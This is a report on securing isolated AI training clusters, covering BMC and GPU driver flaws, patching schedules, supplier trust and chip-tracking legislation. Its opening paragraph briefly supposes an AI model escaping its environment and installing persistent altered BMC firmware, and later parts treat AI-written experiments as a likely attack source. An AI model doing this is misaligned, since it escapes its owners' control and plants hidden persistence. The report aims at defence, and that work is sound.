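Exploiting the Supermicro signature flaws normally requires administrator rights, but on many servers a program with full control of the operating system can command the BMC through an internal channel without a BMC password. GPUBreach gave an ordinary program that level of control. An intruder, or an AI model that had escaped its environment, could then install altered BMC firmware, which would remain even if the owner wiped the server. Moore advises owners to disable the internal channel. Owners should first check that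 their update tools don't need it.

A malicious part inside the server can attack the BMC too. The BMC queries network cards, GPUs and power supplies for information about themselves over a shared internal connection, and Moore found that nothing authenticates the replies. Some BMCs also mishandled replies that gave false lengths. Malicious firmware on a network card could therefore give an attacker a way into the BMC, and isolation does not prevent this.

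| Weakness | What an attacker needs | Could an imported file deliver the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro signature flaws | Administrator rights, or an administrator who installs the file | Yes |
| Supermicro memory errors during the check | The same | Yes |
| Supermicro test key | The private half of the key and a way to install firmware | Yes, if the production-key check also fails |
| Unsigned configuration backups | Administrator rights, or an administrator who restores the backup | Yes |
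| AMI's password bypass | A network connection to the BMC | No |
| Login flaw in NVIDIA's study | A network connection to the BMC | No |
| False replies from a component | A malicious part, or altered firmware on a genuine one | Possibly, as an update for that part |

For an isolated cluster, the tampered update file is the most worrying of these. Binarly describes an attacker who tricks an administrator into installing an altered image. In an isolated cluster, the attacker can skip the persuasion needed on a connected network, because staff routinely download firmware, carry it in and install it. The attacker only needs to change the file before it reaches the checkpoint. The BMC's signature check should then catch the change, but on the affected Supermicro boards it could miss it.

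Official severity scores do not capture this well. Supermicro scored its September 2025 flaws as exploitable over a network by someone with administrator rights. CISA's score, listed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12007* (2026), is for an attacker with local access and no special rights. The same record includes an automated forecast from September 30, 2026, which put the chance of exploitation at about 0.1%. Such forecasts are based largely on observed attacks, so they are little help in judging the risk from a state targeting one particular cluster.

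Checks outside the BMC offer better protection. Comparing the file with the maker's published hash would reveal an altered image, unless the attacker had replaced the hash too. Testing the update on a spare server is less useful, because a careful attacker would make the altered BMC behave normally and report the expected version. Reading the flash chip directly would still reveal the altered code.

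Owners of the affected Supermicro boards also have to install the January 2026 fix through the old, faulty check. They should compare that file's hash with particular care, because an altered copy could pass the check and then report that the fix was in place.

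## Whether to install each update or hold a fixed version

The Supermicro fix is clearly worth installing, because the old firmware can accept an altered file. Most updates are harder to decide on, because each one closes known flaws but also adds new code that few people outside the manufacturer have read, and it may break a working cluster. Holding the cluster at one version avoids both problems and gives outsiders time to study that version, but the version's flaws gradually become public.

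In the NVIDIA forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for a financial company's isolated servers asked whether they had to install the fix for a security flaw. Only a person or program already on the server could exploit the flaw, and every update had to go through an offline transfer and change control.

Supporters of freezing would probably advise this site not to update the servers, since outsiders can't reach them and any change could cause an outage. Supporters of prompt updates would reply that a disloyal employee needs only one such flaw to take over a server, and that NVIDIA has just told everyone where to look by publishing its bulletin. The right choice depends on how many flaws there are, who could use them and how much work each update takes.

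### The growth in patches

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA published a bulletin covering 114 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the "display driver", NVIDIA's name for the GPU driver that servers without screens also use. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. The affected parts of the driver included its kernel code and firmware, so some of the vulnerabilities were in parts that owners cannot read.

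HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reported that the other 16 flaws were in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. One of them, CVE-2026-47574, was the bulletin's only critical flaw, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

Earlier bulletins listed far fewer flaws. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates* covered one from autumn 2024 with at least eight, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October 2025 listed six. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 in the May 2026 bulletin. The September bulletin listed about eight times as many as the one in May.

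NVIDIA's other products show the same trend. The tracking site stack.watch counted 34 NVIDIA vulnerabilities in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 by mid-November. The 2024 figure is probably too low, because NVIDIA credits outside researchers with about 60 flaws with 2024 CVE numbers. Even so, the count more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and the average severity score rose from 6.7 to 7.3.

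NVIDIA does not appear to have explained the jump in September. The most likely cause is that people now use AI to search for flaws. A little direct evidence comes from NVIDIA's acknowledgments, which credit an automated discovery engine, Atuin, and researchers at the Chinese company Tencent for one flaw with a 2025 identifier. The indirect evidence is stronger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities across the software industry.

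Open-source software has had a similar surge in reported vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes that number to AI bug hunting and reports that the kernel's maintainers feel overwhelmed. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Since the surges in Linux and NVIDIA's software came at about the same time, better searching is a more plausible explanation than a sudden fall in the quality of NVIDIA's code.

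Many newly published driver flaws may be years old, in which case a frozen driver contains them too. NVIDIA published well over 100 driver flaws between October 2025 and September 2026. Some affect only Windows or recently added code, but a cluster that froze its driver in September 2025 may have many of the others. Freezing does keep out flaws in code that NVIDIA adds later, but nobody has counted those flaws yet.

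### What an attacker needs

The totals overstate the danger to an isolated cluster. Clusters that train large models usually give each job whole GPUs, so they don't run the virtual GPU software and aren't affected by any of its 16 flaws in the September bulletin, including the critical one.

The six flaws from October 2025 are a convenient sample. The table assumes that every user is vetted and no outsider can reach the servers.

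| Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Urgency in an isolated Linux cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual GPU manager uses an unset memory address | Control of the host from a virtual machine | None, unless the cluster uses virtual GPUs |
| Video decoder reads outside its memory | Some information, or a crash | Low |
| Three errors in which the driver follows an empty address | A crash | Low |
| Timing error in the Linux driver | Higher privileges and the ability to run code | High if the cluster runs unreviewed programs |

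Therefore, only one of the six calls for a quick update, and only at some sites. A crash during a long training run can still be expensive, but an employee who wanted to stop a run could usually do so without exploiting the driver.

The May 2026 flaws are similar. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 15, one more than TechRadar, and all require local access, meaning the attacker can already run programs on the server. At least one, CVE-2026-24198, also requires high privileges, so exploiting it would gain the attacker little.

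The most serious flaw was CVE-2026-24187, which the forum post asked about. The Linux driver kept using memory after releasing it, which could let an attacker put false data there and run their own code with higher privileges. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists the flaw's score as 8.8, while Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws as low. Each site has to decide which rating fits, because the risk depends on who and what can run programs on its servers.

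Vetted users can still run unvetted code. A researcher may import a malicious software package, and some labs let AI models write and run their own experiments. GPUBreach used memory errors in NVIDIA's driver to give an ordinary program control of a whole server, according to a LinkedIn post by one of its developers that The Hacker News quoted. A cluster that runs code nobody has reviewed should therefore treat a local flaw like CVE-2026-24187 as urgent.

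Some of the worst flaws for an isolated cluster are in its other equipment, such as network switches. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed three flaws it had found in its own switch software. One of them, CVE-2026-24184, affects many versions of Cumulus Linux, the operating system on some NVIDIA switches. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) explains that an attacker could send the switch a malformed LLDP message, which devices use to announce themselves to their neighbors, and possibly run code on it. The attacker doesn't need to log in, so any compromised server connected to the switch could try this.

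The management software can be just as exposed. In September, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which automates server setup and maintenance. One flaw is a set of login details built into the program, which Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) lists with a severity score of 9.8. A site that uses this software has good reason to install the fix quickly, even if it keeps its GPU driver at a fixed version, because an attacker inside the cluster may be able to reach the software.

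Flaws that let an attacker run code remotely may become more common. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to be of this kind.

### Why one fix changes several components

To fix a single flaw, an owner usually has to replace more than the faulty part. The forum post lists the site's servers with their driver versions, so a reader can work out what each one needs. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives the first Linux versions with the May fixes as 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. The digits before the first dot identify the branch, a series of releases that NVIDIA maintains together.

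| Installed driver | GPUs | Servers | What the May 2026 fix requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580.173.02 | A100, L40S, H100 | 3 | Nothing, already fixed |
| 580.65.06 | L4 | 3 | A newer R580 version |
| 535.261.03 | A100 | 3 | A newer R535 version, or another branch |
| 535.129.03 | L40S | 1 | A newer R535 version, or another branch |
| 575.57.08 | H100 NVL | 1 | Another branch |

Eight of the 11 servers need an update. The H100 NVL server is the hardest case because it runs the R575 driver branch, for which NVIDIA released no fix. R575 almost certainly has the flaw, since both an older and a newer branch have it, though the list of affected versions is unclear about R575. The owner has to move the server to a different branch, most likely R580, which brings in many changes besides the fix.

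The administrator first has to replace the kernel module, the GSP firmware and libcuda together, because all three must come from the same release. If the administrator installs the new libcuda while the old module is still running, CUDA programs fail with a version error until somebody reloads the module or restarts the server. Servers whose GPUs communicate through NVSwitch chips, such as the site's eight-GPU H100 machine, also need a matching version of Fabric Manager, the program that configures those chips. A site that uses attestation also needs the measurement file for the new driver.

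The kernel module also has to fit the server's Linux kernel, which has its own security updates. Ubuntu's kernel for NVIDIA systems had at least three between July 6 and September 10, 2026. Ubuntu's *USN-8508-1* (2026), from July 6, fixed code for GPUs, fast network cards and drives, all of which an AI cluster uses. *USN-8623-1* (2026), from July 29, fixed only code for Arm processors, so an owner with Intel or AMD processors could skip it. *USN-8748-1* (2026), from September, fixed many parts of the network and file-system code. A kernel update requires a restart and often a newly compiled NVIDIA module.

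CUDA is more flexible about driver versions. Each major CUDA version needs a minimum driver (R525 for CUDA 12, R580 for CUDA 13), and programs built for older CUDA versions normally keep working on newer drivers. A driver update therefore rarely forces an owner to change the CUDA libraries. However, a cluster that stays on R535 cannot normally run software built for CUDA 13. As an exception to the rule that libcuda and the kernel module must match, NVIDIA offers a compatibility package for data-centre GPUs that runs a newer libcuda on an older kernel module. It covers only combinations that NVIDIA supports.

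Network cards and management controllers have their own version requirements. A card's firmware has to work with its driver on the server, and manufacturers test particular sets of versions together, such as the 21 firmware components in the DGX B300 package. An owner who updates only one component may end up with a combination that nobody has tested.

NVIDIA also announces flaws in these parts separately. Vulners lists a bulletin for the network cards' host software from July 2025 and another for a microcontroller in the B300 from March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) warned in August of flaws in Unified Fabric Manager, which manages NVIDIA's cluster networks. An owner could have faced seven announcements between July 6 and September 30: this advisory, the three kernel updates, and NVIDIA's bulletins for switches, Infrastructure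 Controller and the GPU driver. Not every cluster uses all of these products, but few owners could test and install each fix at that pace.

### How long NVIDIA supports a branch

NVIDIA's new-feature driver branches get the latest functions but only a short period of support. A production branch for data-centre GPUs normally gets fixes for about a year, and a long-term support branch for three years.

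| Type of branch | Normal support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | Until a newer branch replaces it | R575 |
| Production | About one year | R595 |
| Long-term support | Three years | R535, until mid-2026; R580, until 2028 |

A long-term branch is the closest thing NVIDIA offers to a frozen version that still gets security fixes. New releases in the branch contain mostly fixes, so there is less new code to study and less that could break. But they also include changes unrelated to security, and each release ships the closed parts as new binaries.

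The forum site's four R535 servers show what happens when such a branch ends. The owner could get the May fix within R535, which was a fairly small change. But NVIDIA had planned to end support for R535 around mid-2026, so the owner should not count on R535 fixes for the flaws announced in September. Moving these servers to R580 in May would have avoided a second round of testing.

R580 is the last driver branch for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that these GPUs now get only security fixes, which NVIDIA plans to provide through 2028. The owner of a V100 cluster can therefore stay on R580 for now and still patch known flaws. However, if a new Linux kernel breaks the driver in a way unrelated to security, the owner may have to stay on the old kernel.

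After 2028, researchers will keep finding flaws in newer drivers, and the abandoned driver will contain some of the same code. NVIDIA usually lists only supported branches in its bulletins, so V100 owners won't learn from them which new flaws affect their driver. They also can't repair the closed kernel module. Their options are to run only reviewed programs on the V100s, move the cards to a separate network with nothing valuable on it, or retire them.

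### An illustrative update of 1,000 servers

Suppose the owner of an isolated cluster of 1,000 eight-GPU servers wants to install a new driver and a new firmware package. The numbers of days below are assumptions chosen to show which steps take the most time. The emergency column is for an update that replaces only the driver.

| Step | Routine update | Emergency driver fix |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bulletin, download and check the files | 2 days | 1 day |
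| Test on servers outside the cluster | 10 days | 2 days |
| Carry the files through the checkpoint | 5 days | 1 day |
| Run on 20 servers inside the cluster | 3 days | 1 day |
| Update the other 980 servers | 20 days | 2 days |
| **From disclosure to full installation** | **40 days** | **7 days** |

In the routine update, staff take 49 servers out of service each day. They first drain the servers, sending them no new jobs and letting current ones finish or save their progress. Draining might take three hours, and updating the firmware takes another 46 minutes at the speed NVIDIA gives for a DGX B300 with parallel updates. Cutting the power, installing the driver, restarting and running a test job might bring the total to six hours.

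The 1,000 servers would then lose 6,000 server-hours, or 0.6% of the 960,000 in the 40 days, so lost computing time is a weak argument for holding a fixed version. Most of the delay comes from testing and from updating the servers in small groups, both of which limit the damage if the release is faulty.

Updates disrupt more work if one training job uses the whole cluster. Taking 49 servers offline could stop the job on all 1,000 unless the owner has spares. It may be better to pause the job once and update every server together, but then a faulty release affects all of them. The owner could also hold the versions fixed until the training run ends and update before the next one starts.

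Some companies take longer than ten days to test an update. Dassault Systèmes, which makes design software, accepted NVIDIA's July driver as compatible with its certified workstations in *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), dated September 3, more than a month after the end of July. The owner of a training cluster needs different tests but also has to check that important programs still work.

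The routine schedule can't keep up with monthly firmware releases. Staff would still be installing one package when the next came out, so some part of the cluster would always be changing. An owner who tried to install every release would run two versions side by side for much of the year, which makes faults harder to trace.

### A fixed branch with selected updates

A middle course is to stay on a long-term branch and install its updates on a schedule, with emergency updates for the few flaws that someone inside the cluster could exploit to do serious harm. For most owners in 2026, that branch would be R580, if it supports their GPUs. They would move to the next long-term branch early enough to test the change properly before support for R580 ends.

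If routine updates begin every 90 days and each takes up to 40 days to install fully, a flaw that NVIDIA announces just after one begins could remain unfixed for up to 130 days. That delay is acceptable for a flaw that only crashes a GPU, but if the cluster runs unreviewed code, it is too long for a flaw that gives an ordinary program control of the server.

To decide which flaws can wait, staff need to know whether the cluster runs the faulty component, who or what can send it harmful input, and what an attacker would gain. In May, the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) judged the flaws in the Linux GPU driver more relevant to it than those NVIDIA had fixed in two programs for running AI models. Within an isolated cluster, an attack is more likely to start on servers that run AI-written experiments than on those that run one reviewed training program, so the experiment servers should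 usually get a driver fix first.

| Flaw | Servers that run only reviewed code | Servers that run unreviewed code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187, higher privileges through the GPU driver | Next routine update | Emergency update |
| CVE-2026-24184, malformed message to a switch | Emergency update if one compromised server could reach many others | Emergency update |
| CVE-2026-65113, login details built into Infrastructure Controller | Emergency update if the software is in use | Emergency update if the software is in use |
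| CVE-2026-47574, virtual GPU manager | Ignore if virtual GPUs are not in use | Ignore if virtual GPUs are not in use |

An owner can sometimes block a flaw without installing anything. If the cluster doesn't need LLDP, for instance, an administrator could turn it off on the switch ports that face the servers until the fix is ready. For some flaws in the open kernel module, a specialist could also copy only the fix into the installed version.

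The test cluster should be as similar to the real one as the owner can afford. One spare server is enough to test whether an update installs and starts, but testing whether NCCL still moves data quickly between servers requires at least two, with the same network cards and switches as the real cluster. A good test repeats a training job whose speed and results are already known. A drop in speed, or a change in the results beyond normal rounding differences, would be a reason to delay the update.

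Owners should also keep a copy of every package they have installed, with its hash, measurement files and settings. NVIDIA may remove an old version from its website, and an owner may need it to rebuild a server or find out when a fault first appeared. Owners should store this archive outside the cluster, because an intruder could use old packages to bring back known flaws.

Keeping an archive of old firmware doesn't guarantee that an owner can reinstall it. NVIDIA does not support returning to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier on Hopper server boards once 1.8.0 is installed. This can also stop an owner from keeping a cluster on one version, because a replacement board comes with the firmware installed at the factory. If that is 1.8.0 or later and the rest of the cluster uses 1.7.1, the owner has to run mixed versions, update the other servers or find a board with older firmware. An owner who intends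 to keep a cluster on a fixed version for years should therefore buy spare boards at the start and check their firmware versions on delivery.

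## Whether the manufacturer could itself be the threat

An owner who freezes a cluster at one version, tests every update on a spare server and compares every hash still depends on the manufacturer's good intentions. NVIDIA both signs the firmware and publishes its correct hashes, so harmful firmware from the company itself would pass all of these checks.

A manufacturer might ship harmful code by choice, under a government's order, or unknowingly, because an employee or intruder working for someone else inserted it. A deliberate choice is the least likely of these at a company like NVIDIA, which would lose many customers if anyone found out. Commercial self-interest is weaker protection against a government order, which the company may be legally unable to refuse or disclose. The company's self-interest also doesn't deter an employee who is secretly working for someone else, and colleagues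 could sign that employee's code without knowing it is harmful.

Customers of other technology companies have been harmed in similar ways. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. For decades the company sold governments machines whose encryption its owners could break. In 2020 investigators found a backdoor that intruders had planted in updates from SolarWinds, a US software company. SolarWinds had signed the updates and distributed them to as many as 18,000 customers.

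| View | What the owner still trusts the manufacturer with | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is enough | All the code, and the measurements used to check it | Refusing an update |
| Owners must read the source | The closed firmware and the chip | Building and signing the kernel modules themselves |
| Outsiders can examine binaries | Encrypted firmware, and giving reviewers the complete source | Someone finding the hidden code |
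| Closed code can be contained | Correct results, and not damaging the hardware | Barriers and cross-checks that use other companies' equipment |

A hostile manufacturer could put a backdoor in the chip itself, where no check on firmware would find it, as people who rely on the signature point out. But engineers have to finish a chip's design long before anyone knows which customer will own a particular unit. The manufacturer can release a firmware update within weeks of a political crisis. The update can also target one customer, because each H100 has its own identity key and firmware could behave differently on chosen GPUs. The owner of an isolated cluster can refuse such an update, and is therefore better protected against a future order than against a backdoor already in the hardware.

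### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU it had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator demanded documents and an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks". About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed NVIDIA to resume H20 sales, which it had blocked in April.

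The regulator cited unnamed US AI experts for its claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Both points concern what NVIDIA could build or might have to build, and neither is evidence that the H20 contains a tracker or a remote off switch.

NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeats the denial and argues that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for law enforcement. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it is not evidence that none exists. NVIDIA offered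 no source code or independent inspection to support its denial.

Both sides also had something to gain. NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, while China has its own accelerator makers to promote.

An outsider could not have ruled out a kill switch by testing an H20, since a secret shutdown command could be as hard to trigger by chance as the hidden triggers that fuzzers miss. To rule one out, investigators would need the source code for all the GPU's firmware, including the code in its permanent memory, and a way to confirm that the binaries were built from it. They would also have to take sample chips apart and compare the circuits with the design, because a circuit can shut off a chip without using firmware.

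A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a remote command would have to reach it through the server. In an isolated cluster, that command would have to be hidden in an imported file. A shutdown programmed for a set date would not need a command.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US proposal that the Chinese regulator cited, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

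Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to include it with two other bills on exports to China, and that the Chinese embassy objected. According to MeriTalk, the House passed its defense bill that month by 219 to 206, while the Senate's was stalled.

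On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed from a lawmaker, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its wording could still change.

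The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on June 28 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that the department names. It could be any of these:

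- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another organization the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by network ping
- another method, or a combination, that the department finds convincing

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and several other conditions were met. The text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, so a check would probably come as software or firmware.

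The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten additional employees to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not include manufacturers' spending on tracking or owners' spending on inspections. Ten people could not regularly inspect data centres around the world, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

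### Whether the bill rules out a kill switch

Supporters present the Act as a safeguard against kill switches. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, writes that one clause ensures the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, goes further in *The Chip Security Act* and claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware.

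The June wording is weaker. Under it, nothing in the Act may be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause limits what the Act itself orders but does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, and another clause leaves the department's other export-control powers untouched.

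The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, reports that the Senate's 2025 version would have required two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's version drops this phrase but still calls for a study of ways to prevent unauthorized use, which could include disabling a chip.

Some lawmakers want chips that cannot run without permission. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Foster now intends to propose a law in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs.

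A licence that runs out could affect an isolated cluster more than a remote kill switch would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a 2024 proposal by RAND, a research organization, under which each licence would allow a chip to do a limited amount of processing. The chip could enforce this limit without a network connection, and would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. The owner would then need a new licence from outside, which a government could withhold.

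### Arguments over tracking

Supporters argue that the US cannot enforce its export rules if it doesn't know where chips go. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. CAIS Action Fund adds that reliable tracking could let the US sell more chips to allies, because the government would not have to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common.

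They also say a location check need not be a backdoor, because the owner would know about it and control it, and it would have no access to the owner's models or data. That distinction is sound in principle, but an owner could confirm these properties only if the manufacturer published the code, which Huizenga's version does not require.

Opponents of location tracking worry mainly about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that customers in the US and allied countries buy the same chips, so a flaw in the tracking code could reveal the location of military computers or give an attacker a way in. It also argues that people can fake some location data, and that an accurate location may not be enough. A server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese customer.

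The Center was writing about the 2025 bill, so its claim that the mechanisms would need additional components fits the June version less well, but its concern about new flaws still applies. Huizenga's text itself calls for the department to study whether later improvements to the mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

Another critic, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Rehman points out that audits need only be "periodic", so a site could move incriminating objects elsewhere before the auditors arrive. Rehman also objects that the deadline for the first requirements has grown from 180 days to a year.

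Tracking now seems more likely to be feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had answered "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm the account.

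NVIDIA's own Fleet Intelligence tool is stronger evidence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs, and it already covers more than 100,000 of them. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a managed service available as an open-source project.

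This supports the Chinese regulator's claim that NVIDIA can track chips, but not its claim about disabling them. It also weakens part of NVIDIA's reply to critics, which was that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the US, though it is not a hidden backdoor.

### Checking the location of an isolated cluster

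In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU signs with its own key and sends back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 km and the GPU is at most 300 km away. A GPU in Shanghai could not appear to be near a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, because its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delays can only make a GPU look farther away, but a thief who extracted its key could answer from a computer closer to the server.

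Each millisecond the GPU takes to sign adds 150 km to the possible distance. The checker therefore needs a nearby server and a good estimate of the signing time to locate a chip within about 50 miles, the accuracy that CAIS Action Fund cites.

None of this works on an isolated cluster. Drives could carry the random number in and the signed reply out, but a delay of hours or days would be consistent with a GPU anywhere on Earth. A reference server inside the cluster would show only that the GPUs were close to that server, and somebody would still have to confirm where the server was. Fleet Intelligence has the same problem because, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it relies on server data and communication delays.

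| Method in the June version | Works in an isolated cluster? | What the owner has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Audits or inventories | Yes | Inspectors inside the site |
| Statement from a US-headquartered company | Yes | That company's continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal |
| Network ping | No | An outside connection |
| Another approved method | Possibly | Depends on the method |

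Huizenga's version has no specific exemption for isolated clusters. It exempts chips in the United States, and foreign sites can comply through the audits or statements. The owner needs to arrange one of these in advance, because an isolated GPU that never answers a ping can't be told apart from a smuggled one, and the final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

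An inspector would only need to check a sample of the GPUs. If 5% of the chips at a large site were missing, checking 90 chips at random would reveal this 99% of the time. The inspector could bring new random numbers and have each GPU sign one with its own key, which would expose a counterfeit or a swapped label. Surprise visits would work best, but operators will be reluctant to allow them at sites that hold secret models or military data.

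### Three owners of the same firmware

A US laboratory has the least reason to fear a secret order to NVIDIA, because its own government can regulate or prosecute it directly, and the laboratory can challenge an order in court. It has more reason to worry about an infiltrator on NVIDIA's staff, or about flaws in tracking code written for export. The Act's domestic exemption removes the legal requirement but does not bar the code from domestic chips, and NVIDIA might well put the same firmware in chips for every market.

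An allied government depends on another country's goodwill for licences, replacement parts and updates, and relations can worsen during the years a cluster is in use. Inspections or a US record of chip locations could also reveal the size of a secret site. A statement from a US-headquartered company requires that company to control the chips. The department could accept another organization it considers reliable, but it is unclear from the text how the conditions on control would apply to that organization.

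Martin reports that new rules require a licence to export advanced chips even to the friendly countries of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government sees a higher risk of diversion there.

A Chinese buyer has the strongest reason for suspicion, because limiting China's access to AI chips is official US policy. In NVIDIA's November announcement, Huang called protecting US national security a core priority for the company, which might reassure a US laboratory but would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer. Such a buyer could reasonably treat NVIDIA's firmware as potentially hostile even without evidence of a backdoor. Buying from a Chinese maker would remove the exposure to US government orders but would leave the buyer dependent on another company's closed firmware and on the Chinese government.

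All three can benefit from comparing the hashes of the files they receive. If NVIDIA sent an altered firmware file to one customer, that file's hash would differ from everyone else's. If the hashes match, any function aimed at one customer has to be in every customer's copy, where more people might find it. Rival governments are unlikely to cooperate, but a customer can often get the published hash through a partner abroad.

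### A second supplier, escrow and screening

Buying accelerators from a second company limits the damage that an infiltrator at one company can do, and lets the owner check one chip's results against another's. It helps less against a government order if both companies are subject to the same law. NVIDIA and AMD are both American, so an allied government that bought from both would still depend on the US government.

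In source escrow, an independent company holds the source code and releases it if the manufacturer goes bankrupt or stops support. This mainly protects against abandonment. To detect sabotage, the escrow company would have to let reviewers read the source and build it to confirm that the result matches the shipped binary. Even with the GPU firmware's source, an owner could not install a repaired version without NVIDIA's signature. The agreement would therefore also have to cover a signing key or another way to authorize new firmware, and NVIDIA would have strong reasons to refuse.

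Thiergart and colleagues address infiltration directly by including control SA-21, which requires background checks on outside developers of critical components. They would also assign each developer one of five sensitivity levels. The government catalogue on which their draft is based also lists developers' citizenship and the supplier's ownership as possible factors to consider. Another control extends security requirements to subcontractors.

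A single laboratory probably could not make NVIDIA disclose and screen everyone who works on its firmware. A group of large buyers might persuade the company to screen its own staff, or to require two people to approve each firmware change. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against state-backed spies, and think government help may be necessary. Closer ties between NVIDIA and US security agencies, however, could make a secret order seem more likely to foreign customers.

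### Replacing critical parts in-house

Thiergart and colleagues also adopt control SA-20, under which an organization rewrites or custom-builds components that it cannot trust and cannot protect in other ways. They apply it where the risk from a supplier is unacceptable, and tell organizations to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so they can maintain the replacement. They do not name the components or estimate the cost. If replacement isn't possible, the government catalogue suggests measures such as closer auditing.

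An owner can already build or maintain some of this software itself. The easiest step is to build NVIDIA's open kernel modules, although most of that code is still NVIDIA's. A large company could also maintain its own version of OpenBMC on boards that accept the owner's key. The owner would then have to find and fix flaws that other customers might otherwise have reported, and screen its own developers as carefully as it wanted NVIDIA's to be screened.

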